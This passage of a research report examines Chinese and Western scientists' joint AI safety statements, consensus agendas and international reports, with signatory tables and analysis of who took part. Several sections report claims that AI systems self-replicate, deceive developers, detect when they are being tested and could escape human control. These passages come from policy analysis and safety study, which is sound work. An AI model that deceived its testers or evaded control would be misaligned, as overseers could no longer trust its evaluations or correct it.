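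These judgments are sensible, but they concern only risk. Bucknall and colleagues say explicitly that they did not try to work out which areas would be most valuable. Their four areas also leave out much of the research that Chinese and Western safety laboratories do. They barely cover interpretability or new methods of alignment training, though alignment was the most common subject in Concordia AI's count of Chinese papers. A Peking University student deciding whether she can safely work with Berkeley on scalable oversight would find the four dangers helpful but would have to do most of the assessment herself.

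None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. Most work in Britain or North America, at places such as Oxford, Stanford, RAND and the Safe AI Forum. Chinese researchers might have ranked the dangers differently. For instance, they might have worried more about American inspectors in Chinese data centres, or about shared infrastructure that the US government could cut off with a new export rule. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, one of the two lead authors, also helped write the *Bare Minimum* paper with researchers from Fudan and Tsinghua, so the group had Chinese colleagues it could have asked.

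## What have Chinese and Western scientists agreed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

At five meetings between October 2023 and April 2026, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that advanced AI could escape human control or help people cause mass deaths, and that governments shouldn't leave developers to judge these dangers for themselves. Their recommendations are unusually detailed for joint declarations, but they come from a small group. The signatory lists for the first four meetings contain 58 names, 25 of them from Chinese institutions.

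### Founders, money and drafting

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley called the first meeting. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop it and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which has organised the dialogues since. The Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and is now an independent American non-profit. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

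Much of the known money comes from American foundations. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended two grants to the Forum worth $1,167,513 for its AI policy work in general. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $450,000 for the dialogues themselves, in grants from 2025 and 2026. The Forum says it takes no money from AI companies. The dialogues have also been hosted by local partners, including BAAI in Beijing, the Berggruen Institute in Venice, and Shanghai AI Lab and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute in Shanghai.

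The organisers choose whom to invite, and in their accounts they name the conveners and hosts but give no criteria for choosing guests. Each meeting lasts two to four days and produces a joint text. In Beijing, the participants agreed on the text on the first day and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second. Somebody probably brought a draft, since two dozen people are unlikely to have written such a detailed text from scratch in a day. Tsinghua University reports that the scientists and governance experts in London drafted and signed their statement over three days.

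Participants don't have to sign the statements. More than 20 experts came to the first meeting and only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the research institute that Zhang founded. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, attended the Shanghai meeting but is not on its list of signatories, although two of his researchers are. The statements include no votes or dissenting opinions, so outsiders can't tell whether someone who didn't sign objected to the text or had an unrelated reason.

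### Oxford, October 2023

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. The organisers released the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, has the full text in English and Chinese.

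The signatories warned that users could easily get around the safety filters on existing models, and that these models might soon be able to help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. They also warned that future systems might escape human control altogether, and that even a system that did what its designers wanted could weaken existing institutions. They blamed malicious and careless people, and also "reckless competition", which they asked governments to rein in.

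The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. Developers of frontier models would have to submit to independent audits and share their risk assessments with the authorities. Any system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down at once, along with all its copies, but the signatories didn't say what the red lines were. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

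In the English version of the statement, AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades, but in the Chinese version it "will" (将). A hurried translator could easily have introduced this difference, so it does not show that the Chinese scientists were more worried. Still, readers of different versions could honestly disagree about how strong a claim the signatories made.

### Beijing, March 2024

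The Beijing meeting, on 10–11 March 2024, supplied the missing red lines. The signatories named two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control, and argued that both could grow greatly as AI approached or passed human intelligence. They compared the situation to the Cold War, when scientists and governments had worked together to avoid a nuclear catastrophe. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines, which the signatories said were not a complete list:

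- An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This applies to exact copies and to new systems that are at least about as capable.
- It must not take actions that "unduly" increase its own power and influence.
- It must not make people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
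- It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines, or how likely it is to do so.

The ban on deception would help regulators enforce the rest of the list. They would rely heavily on tests to find out whether a system could copy itself or design a weapon, and a system that could reliably fool its testers would pass even if it could do either.

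Some of the lines are hard to apply. In Pan Xudong's tests at Fudan later the same year, AI systems copied themselves without help, but only because the researchers had told them to. The systems crossed the Beijing line if it requires human assistance as well as approval, but not if an instruction is enough. The line on power-seeking is even vaguer. An AI system that manages a company's purchasing needs some influence over suppliers, and the signatories didn't say how to decide how much would be undue.

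To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted each country to register large training runs and powerful models. International auditors would then check whether the country's rules met a global standard. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets, which would give its government a reason to tighten the rules. Developers would have to show that their systems wouldn't cross the lines, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. The signatories repeated the demand that a third of research budgets go to safety, but they didn't propose a deadline or a way to check the spending.

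The chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed. Their signatures are better evidence of sincerity than a professor's, because registration, audits and extra safety spending would cost their companies money. The evidence is still fairly weak, since signing didn't require either company to do anything.

### Venice, September 2024

The scientists focused on institutions when they met in Venice on 5–8 September 2024. They warned that loss of control or malicious use of AI could be catastrophic for everyone, and that nobody yet had the science to prevent it. They called AI safety a global public good because the danger would cross borders, and asked governments to cooperate on it separately from their competition over AI capabilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has three main proposals.

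Under the proposal for emergency preparedness, each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together and get them to adopt a minimum set of measures, such as registering models and agreeing on tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). The body could eventually use penalties, including limits on market access.

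The proposal for safety assurance depends on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to write a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The developer would have to keep monitoring the model after release, partly because AI systems may behave unexpectedly when they interact with one another. The thresholds resemble the yellow lines that Shanghai AI Lab proposed in the same year, and two of the Lab's researchers signed in Venice.

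The signatories also wanted international funds for research on verification, so that governments could check a developer's test results without seeing its secrets. Later methods might let one country check whether another had declared its large training runs, perhaps using special mechanisms on AI chips. Verification is the most ambitious of the Venice proposals because it would let a country sign an agreement without trusting its rival.

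Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the Venice statement was clear about remedies but relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. The criticism is fair. Haas's second criterion is agreement on causes, but most of the Venice text would make sense to someone worried only about terrorists or only about rogue machines. The vagueness may have made the statement easier to sign. The scientists wrote that systems surpassing human intelligence would probably arrive in the coming decades and that many experts thought they were imminent. Someone like Zhang, who thinks human-level AI is decades away, could agree with that sentence as readily as someone who expects it very soon.

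### Shanghai, July 2025

The scientists at the Shanghai meeting on 22–25 July 2025 were much more specific about causes. They claimed, with several examples and case studies, that some existing AI systems already showed the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". According to Gu Yu (2025) in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, they argued that because current systems sometimes deceive their developers, a system more intelligent than people might escape human control or help criminals, with catastrophic results.

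This is the clearest statement of a shared causal belief from any of the dialogues. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed it, noted that earlier statements had mostly treated such risks as a matter for the future. The claim about propensity goes further than the one about capability. Pan, who also signed, had shown only that systems could copy themselves when told to. To show a propensity, researchers must find a system working against its developers without being told to, and then rule out that the test's design encouraged it. Even then, extending the finding from today's models to systems more intelligent than people would be a prediction that nobody can yet test.

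The scientists recommended that governments require developers to test their models rigorously, invite outsiders to attack them, and monitor them before and after release. They also called for countries to agree on "global verifiable red lines" for AI behaviour, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and for researchers to develop systems that are safe by design instead of adding protections afterwards. Most of this had already come up in Beijing and Venice, but the emphasis on verifying behaviour was new. It was added because a rule against deception is of little use if nobody can detect a breach.

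Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and Russell attended in person, while Bengio took part remotely. The scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

### London, April 2026

The London meeting, at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, was mainly about people using AI to attack others. The scientists argued that AI helps malicious groups by enabling people with little skill to do harm and by increasing the harm that skilled people can do. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages.

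The signatories' boldest claim was that, on current trends, groups or individuals outside government with "minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level" cyberattack capabilities within a year, by around April 2027. They said frontier systems could already finish in hours programming work that would take experts weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Together, these abilities might allow a small gang to attack hospitals or power grids on a scale that once required a government's resources. Because the claim has a date, it is one of the few from the dialogues that events could clearly refute, although the word "certain" leaves some room for argument.

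The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds for cyber capability. A model that reached a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay making it widely available. They wanted a legal agreement to enforce this, not just voluntary promises. They considered delay especially important for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. During the delay, trusted defenders such as companies that maintain operating systems could use the model to find and fix flaws. Developers would then check users' identities before giving them access to the most dangerous capabilities. The signatories also wanted governments to share signs of attacks with one another and pay to modernise old software.

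The scientists expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. They cited controlled studies in which AI had helped people plan virology experiments better than the internet alone did, and evidence from mid-2025 that it could help non-experts with some laboratory steps. They wanted mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and other genetic material, so that suppliers could catch someone trying to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter the riskiest biological information out of their training data, though they admitted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge. They proposed graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with officials getting early access to the riskiest models.

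The stakes are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars (数千亿美元) and tens of millions of lives (数千万条生命) in the Chinese version. This looks like a mistake rather than a negotiated difference. It suggests that nobody compared the versions very carefully and that the numbers were included mainly for effect.

The difference between the Chinese and English definitions of a "non-state actor" could matter more. The Chinese definition covers anyone acting without government authorisation. The English one covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. A private hacking company working for an intelligence agency might therefore fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Both definitions leave out attacks by governments, which probably made agreement easier.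 The US and Chinese governments often accuse each other of hacking, but neither wants criminals to be able to shut down its power stations.

### Who signed

The table counts signatories by the country of the institution where they worked, and it counts the Safe AI Forum as American. Its sources are IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* for all four meetings and CHAI for people's jobs at the time of the Oxford meeting.

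| Meeting | China | United States and Canada | Britain | Elsewhere or no employer listed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2023 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| Beijing 2024 | 13 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Venice 2024 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 7 | 31 |
| Shanghai 2025 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 32 |

These figures are approximate because the organisers give some people's later jobs rather than the ones they had when they signed. Zhang went to Venice but is missing from that list, which may be an error.

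Of the 58 people on the lists, 28 signed more than one statement, including 11 of the 25 from Chinese institutions. Six people signed all four: Yao, Bengio, Russell, Gillian Hadfield (a legal scholar who moved from Toronto to Johns Hopkins), Gleave and Heide. Gleave and Heide helped organise the meetings, so their signatures are weak evidence of how far the ideas have spread. In Venice, the Safe AI Forum's staff and Gleave made up five of the 31 signatories. Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell signed again in London.

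Tsinghua has by far the largest share of the Chinese signatures, 17 out of 43, counting Fu Ying, who leads a centre there, and a professor who is also Zhipu's chief scientist. Hosting clearly affected how many people signed from the other institutions. Three people from BAAI signed in Beijing and none in Shanghai. Five of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai worked at one of the two local hosts, and two more came from CAICT, the ministry think tank.

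Only about a quarter of the signatures belong to people whose main work is technical safety research, such as Yang Yaodong of Peking University, Pan of Fudan, or Sam Bowman of Anthropic. The proportion ranged from about a fifth in Beijing to about a third at Oxford. Most of the others were senior computer scientists, policy scholars, officials, executives or organisers. Policy specialists and organisers were the largest group in Venice and Shanghai, making up roughly half the signatories. It is not always clear who counts as a technical safety researcher, and including Bengio and Russell would raise the overall figure to about a third.

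Many of the people who run China's safety laboratories have never signed a statement from the dialogues. Huang Minlie, who leads one of Tsinghua's most productive safety groups, isn't on any of the four lists of signatories. He may agree with the statements, but the dialogues provide no evidence either way.

### What changed between the statements

The scientists have consistently argued that misuse and loss of control are serious dangers, that outsiders should check developers' safety claims, and that countries must coordinate. At Oxford, in Beijing and in Venice, they put the burden of proving safety on developers. In London, they asked developers and governments to agree on the cyber thresholds jointly, which would give companies more say over the rules.

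The proposals became much more detailed. At Oxford the scientists wanted red lines but didn't define any. In Beijing they listed five, and in Venice they explained how early-warning thresholds and safety cases could keep developers away from them. In Beijing they also wanted to ban deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and by the time they met in Shanghai they believed they could already see it. They addressed "leading AI nations" at Oxford and named the United States and China in London.

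The signatories also dropped several demands. The request for a third of research spending appeared at Oxford and in Beijing, became "a significant fraction" of global spending in Venice, and was gone by London. The plans to register models and to make market access depend on safety rules were also gone by London. The word "existential" appears in the Oxford and Beijing statements but not in those from Venice and London. In Beijing the signatories promised to build on their list of red lines at later meetings. In Venice they referred back to the list without adding to it, and in London they wrote about capability thresholds instead.

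The London meeting had a narrower subject, so the scientists may still support the demands they left out. They mentioned loss of control only briefly, saying that the trouble with cyberattacks should be a warning about it. But they may also have left out those demands because they had learned which requests governments ignore. Officials already worry about hackers, and they can start checking orders for synthetic DNA without deciding whether AI might one day seek power.

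### Agreement among invited guests

The people who sign these statements may not be representative of AI experts. Organisers who want a consensus have reason to invite people likely to join one, and guests who dislike the text can leave without signing it. Field's survey found much wider disagreement among AI experts in general. Within China, interest in catastrophic risks may not extend far beyond the people who attend such meetings. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that motivation to address those risks might be limited there, as it is elsewhere, and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth.

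The organisers and their partners have a reasonable case for keeping the meetings small. The Ditchley Foundation, which helped to host the first one, says it brings people together for "frank conversations across divides". A Chinese scientist can admit doubts about a national policy more easily to 20 colleagues than to a hall full of reporters. A small group can also work through a text line by line and take it straight to officials. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, likens the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The magazine is hardly neutral, since the institute co-hosted the Venice meeting and its president signed the statement. Pugwash is also a mixed precedent, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons for signing the treaty that the scientists wanted.

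The objection weakens claims about the whole field more than the claim that these particular people form a community. Haas had fairly small networks in mind, and he didn't require members to represent their profession. For his purposes, it matters more how much the signatories agree on questions that the wording leaves vague. Bengio and Fu both signed in Beijing, though they disagreed publicly about whether developers should release powerful models openly. The Beijing text allowed for both views because it recommended preventing the spread of "the most dangerous technologies" while giving people broad access to the benefits of AI, but didn't specify which of these should apply to an open-weight model.

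The organisers could show outsiders where participants disagree by publishing the names of those who attended but didn't sign the statements, along with the sentences they objected to. But this might lead some guests, especially those who work for a government or an AI company, to stop coming.

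## What do the larger scientific reports and open letters show?

Chinese researchers have contributed to most of the big international documents on AI safety, but they have written only a small part of them. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda, lists 120 people, 22 of them from Chinese institutions. Of the 33 people who wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under Yoshua Bengio, one works at a Chinese institution.

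A name means something different on each kind of document. Someone who signs a one-sentence letter agrees with the sentence but doesn't have to explain why. Someone who helps with a research agenda has to judge which problems deserve money and effort, which usually requires some idea of what makes AI dangerous. People who write an assessment of evidence have the most demanding task, because they must agree on which findings are solid, a requirement close to Haas's shared tests of validity. Reviewers have to agree on much less, since they can comment on a draft and still dislike the result.

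### Two short letters

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhan Xianyuan, a younger researcher at Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, signed it. MIRI notes that Zeng also signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

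At least three people at Chinese institutions signed the extinction statement before the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023. The Carnegie Endowment treats the statement as one of the steps by which senior Chinese figures joined the international discussion of frontier risks. The statement is a single sentence, with no account of how AI might cause extinction or how to prevent it.

The superintelligence statement of October 2025, from the American campaign group the Future of Life Institute, was more definite and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter, reportedly including Yao and Zhang.

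Zhang's support would be a little surprising because he expects human-level AI to take a long time, though someone who thinks the banned technology is decades away gives up very little by supporting a ban. The signatories also included politicians, clergy and celebrities, so the number of signatures measures public alarm and is weak evidence about a network of experts.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories believe the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone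 to slow down yet.

Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* lists seven companies whose staff signed, including Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral, but none from China. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on launch day and found that 267 were anonymous, so a few people from Chinese companies could be among them.

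I would expect few Chinese names whatever Chinese engineers believed.

The letter was a petition to the US government. An engineer at DeepSeek who signed it would have been asking a foreign government that restricts chip sales to her country to help decide how fast her employer could develop AI.

No Chinese reply to the July letter seems to have attracted much attention. The strong reactions came in September, when Amodei published an essay asking frontier companies to slow down. He also asked Washington to tighten controls on chips for China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American models. He expected these measures to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

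Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026) collected posts from that week by engineers at Chinese companies. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, had argued the day before Amodei's essay that leaders can withstand a pause and newcomers can't. A general pause is a precaution for a company in front, but it could shut out a company that is catching up before it reaches the frontier. Ronny He, an engineer at MiniMax in Shanghai, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and then change its rules.

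State media were harsher. China Daily called the proposal "self-serving", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts in the state-run Global Times who thought that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. Yet on the day of the China Daily editorial, China's standards body released a new version of its AI safety framework. Its drafters warned that AI was moving towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that this might escape human control. Amodei had given much the same reason for slowing down.

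Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a December forum in Hong Kong where senior Chinese scientists were still objecting to calls to slow down. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that "development is paramount". But he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a position close to the IDAIS red line on self-improvement. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, and wanted incident reporting to be mandatory. Xue Lan, the moderator, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

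These people were rejecting a slowdown that American executives proposed alongside export controls. Their views on one that applied equally to China and the United States are hard to infer. Tsinghua CISS found Chinese company leaders increasingly willing to discuss preparing for artificial general intelligence, and named Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai. Both stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment, which a company can do without slowing down.

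### An early joint argument in *Science*

Co-authoring a journal article is a stronger commitment than signing a letter, because co-authors endorse every step of the argument. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024, had 25 authors. Four worked at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang and Xue at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at East China University of Political Science and Law. The others included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

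"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" describes companies racing to build general systems that can act on their own. It explains how such a system might escape human control through wrong goals, deception and a search for influence, much as the Peking University survey does. It also cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

They therefore called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. They also called on governments to set up rules that tighten automatically when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to be ready to license development or halt it. The first IDAIS statement includes the same demand for a third of research spending. That isn't independent confirmation, because Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell worked on both, and an early version of the article had come out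 in the week before the IDAIS statement.

The article is an opinion piece with no experiments, but it is good evidence of a shared causal belief, at least among the four Chinese authors, because it explains how loss of control might happen and connects that explanation to a policy. None of the four ran any of the technical safety laboratories.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government brought together more than a hundred researchers, officials and company staff on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Xue and Zhang sat on the eight-member planning committee. The draft drew largely on proposals in the first International AI Safety Report and similar lists, and was revised after participants commented. The final version divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

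Participants from 13 countries attended the second meeting on 18–19 May 2026. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone wasn't working. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

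The 2026 agenda doesn't rank its priorities, but it identifies three as critical in light of the past year. One is misuse, above all cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual abuse images. The agenda calls for harder tests of what models can do for an attacker, and for tools that help defenders fix software faster. It says a major biological attack using AI might be possible "within months or years", an unusually blunt forecast for a document with so many names on it.

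Another priority in the agenda is open-weight models, which it estimated to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who downloads such a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The agenda therefore called for methods that make a model lose dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that retraining can't easily restore it. Until those exist, it considered filtering the training data the hardest safeguard to remove, because the model never learns the material. One contributor worked for Alibaba, which publishes many of its Qwen models openly. This is some evidence that the agenda is serious, although the contributor made no promise on the company's behalf.

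The remaining priority is AI that undermines human control. Some models can now tell when they are being tested, which makes their results harder to trust. Developers also increasingly use one AI system to check another. If both systems have the same faults, people may get a falsely reassuring report with no simple way to discover the error. The agenda calls for tests that still work on models that can detect them, ways of verifying the AI supervisors, and red lines precise enough to apply. Alignment researchers at both Fudan and Berkeley would recognise all of these items.

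A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it. The report compares rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union.

The three lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Kwan Yee Ng, also of Concordia AI, was one of four other writing coordinators. So people at a Chinese institution helped draft the text as well as approve it, though Concordia AI's main business is connecting the two sides. No professor or laboratory researcher in China was on the writing team.

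The writers sent their draft to the steering committee and all participants, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments, aiming to keep "points of broad consensus". Contributors took part as individuals, and the writers' account of the process mentions no vote and no way to record dissent. A proposal that half the participants disliked would presumably have been dropped or made vaguer without readers knowing.

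The choice of subject also made agreement easier. The writers excluded policy research, and their summary for policymakers covers seven areas, including child safety and mental health, but has no heading for political content or state surveillance, where Chinese and Western contributors would have had the most to argue about. They justified cooperation on the rest by comparing AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information because a crash hurts them both.

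### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit in 2023 asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Bengio has chaired it since. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition in February. They assessed evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the available safeguards work, but made no policy recommendations. They narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered.

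The writers had full control over the content, including which reviewers' comments to accept. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a combined draft went to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, ran the secretariat.

Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members to the panel for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The countries included China, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. According to the panel list, Zeng Yi held the Chinese seat in July 2025. The list also included an American government lawyer, but by the following February the United States was no longer on the panel and had declined to back the report. Many American scientists still worked on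 it. Panel membership is therefore a better guide to what a government wants than to what the country's researchers think.

Yao and Zhang were two of the 24 senior advisers, who reviewed the draft. Ng was again in the writing group. Nobody from a Chinese institution was a lead writer, chapter lead or core writer. Eighteen companies reviewed the text, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, but none were Chinese. This leaves a gap in an assessment of frontier AI, because staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba would know things about their own models that outsiders have to guess.

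The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement better than the Singapore Consensus does. Under rules published by the UK government (2024), its writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and they may note dissenting views if efforts to reach a consensus fail. The 2026 edition left open whether AI progress would slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate sharply by 2030. It also reported wide disagreement about loss of control, which some experts find implausible and others consider likely enough to deserve attention because the damage could be great. Economists disagreed about how many jobs AI would eliminate.

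The summary presents these as disagreements among experts in general and doesn't sort them by country. Zhang's long forecast and Bengio's shorter one would both fit well within its range. The report therefore accurately reflects the state of knowledge, but readers can infer almost nothing about a senior adviser's position in a dispute from seeing his name in it.

How people use the report may be more informative than who reviewed it. AI Safety in China describes Chinese experts citing it as evidence that general-purpose AI is advancing rapidly and that managing its risks has become a global problem. They also warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective response. Their choice to cite a Montreal-led assessment suggests that they expected a Chinese policy audience to take its evidence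 seriously.

### The same few people?

The table counts people by the institution listed beside their names. "Core four" means Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng, the Chinese scientists and scholars who appear most often.

| Document and role | People | At Chinese institutions | Core four among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* article 2024, authors | 25 | 4 | Yao, Zhang, Xue |
| IDAIS statements 2023–2025, signatories | 58 | 25 | All four |
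| Singapore Consensus 2025, planning committee | 8 | 2 | Zhang, Xue |
| Singapore Consensus 2026, steering committee | 14 | 5 | Yao, Zhang, Xue |
| Singapore Consensus 2026, everyone else | 106 | 17 | None |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, senior advisers | 24 | 2 | Yao, Zhang |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, writers | 33 | 1 | None |

At the most senior level, the Chinese presence depends on very few people. Zhang was an author, signatory, organiser or adviser in every row of the table that has a core member. On the Western side, Bengio and Russell had a part in all of these documents, and any field sends its most famous members to meetings with ministers. But one person's retirement would matter more on the Chinese side. If Yao and Zhang both stopped, the senior advisers to the safety report would include nobody from China.

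The group is widening among less senior people. The 17 other Chinese names on the 2026 Singapore Consensus include four from Shanghai AI Lab, two from the ministry think tank CAICT, and one each from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and the safety company RealAI. Three work at universities, including Pan Xudong of Fudan, and three work at Concordia AI. Zhou Bowen, who attended the Shanghai dialogue without signing its statement, joined the steering committee. These people build models, test them or write standards. Some of the company staff may be based outside China.

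Contributing to the agenda was a smaller commitment than signing an IDAIS statement, which may be why more company employees could do it. A Huawei engineer can agree that research is needed on how to stop agents from leaking passwords without endorsing an international body that could delay Huawei's products. Some heads of important laboratories are not among the 120 contributors, including Huang Minlie of Tsinghua and Yang Yaodong of Peking University, although Yang has signed IDAIS statements.

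The documents also share writers, so they aren't independent evidence of opinion. Mindermann was an author of the *Science* article, advised Bengio during the planning of the 2026 safety report, and was a lead writer of the Singapore agenda. Casper and Ng wrote for both the safety report and the Singapore agenda, and the agenda took many of its research proposals from the report. A small group of shared writers may be why the same warning about deceptive models appears in each document.

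Joint documents drafted from the Chinese side would be a better test, and a few exist. Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a framework for managing frontier risks, with the United Nations at its centre, in a report for the World Internet Conference that AI Safety in China summarises. The UN's scientific panel on AI may eventually provide another test. Two of the panel's 40 members are from China and two are from the United States, with terms that run until February 2029, according to IISD, a Canadian think tank that follows UN negotiations.

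## Are researchers from the rest of Asia, Africa and Latin America part of the network?

Singapore is close to the centre of the network, and its researchers and officials help decide what the shared documents cover. Japan and South Korea take part mainly through government institutes. A few people in India, Africa and Latin America know the network's leading members and share many of their beliefs about what makes AI dangerous. But they rarely draft the network's documents, and several of them think it neglects the harm AI is already doing in their countries.

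### Why "non-Western" is not one group

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya belong to an international network of ten government members that compare ways of testing AI, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China, India and all Latin American countries are not members. Membership does not reliably indicate capacity, since Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa, which means Kenya joined without the kind of body that Britain or Singapore has.

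Research output varies just as much. ETO counted 2,327 AI safety articles with Indian authors for 2019–2024, the fifth-highest total worldwide, and 931 with Japanese authors. Singapore and South Korea published too few to reach the top ten, but for highly cited articles Singapore ranks seventh with 165 and South Korea tenth with 99. Nanyang Technological University contributed to 75 of Singapore's. At least 17 per cent of Singapore's safety articles are therefore highly cited, compared with about 14 per cent for the United States and China and 4 per cent for India.

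The number of Indian articles rose by 1,481 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while the number of American articles rose by 66 per cent. India's percentage is larger because it started with far fewer articles. If both countries had grown at a steady rate each year, India would have published about 65 articles in 2019 and just over 1,000 in 2024, and the United States about 1,500 and 2,500. Each would have added roughly 1,000 articles to its yearly output.

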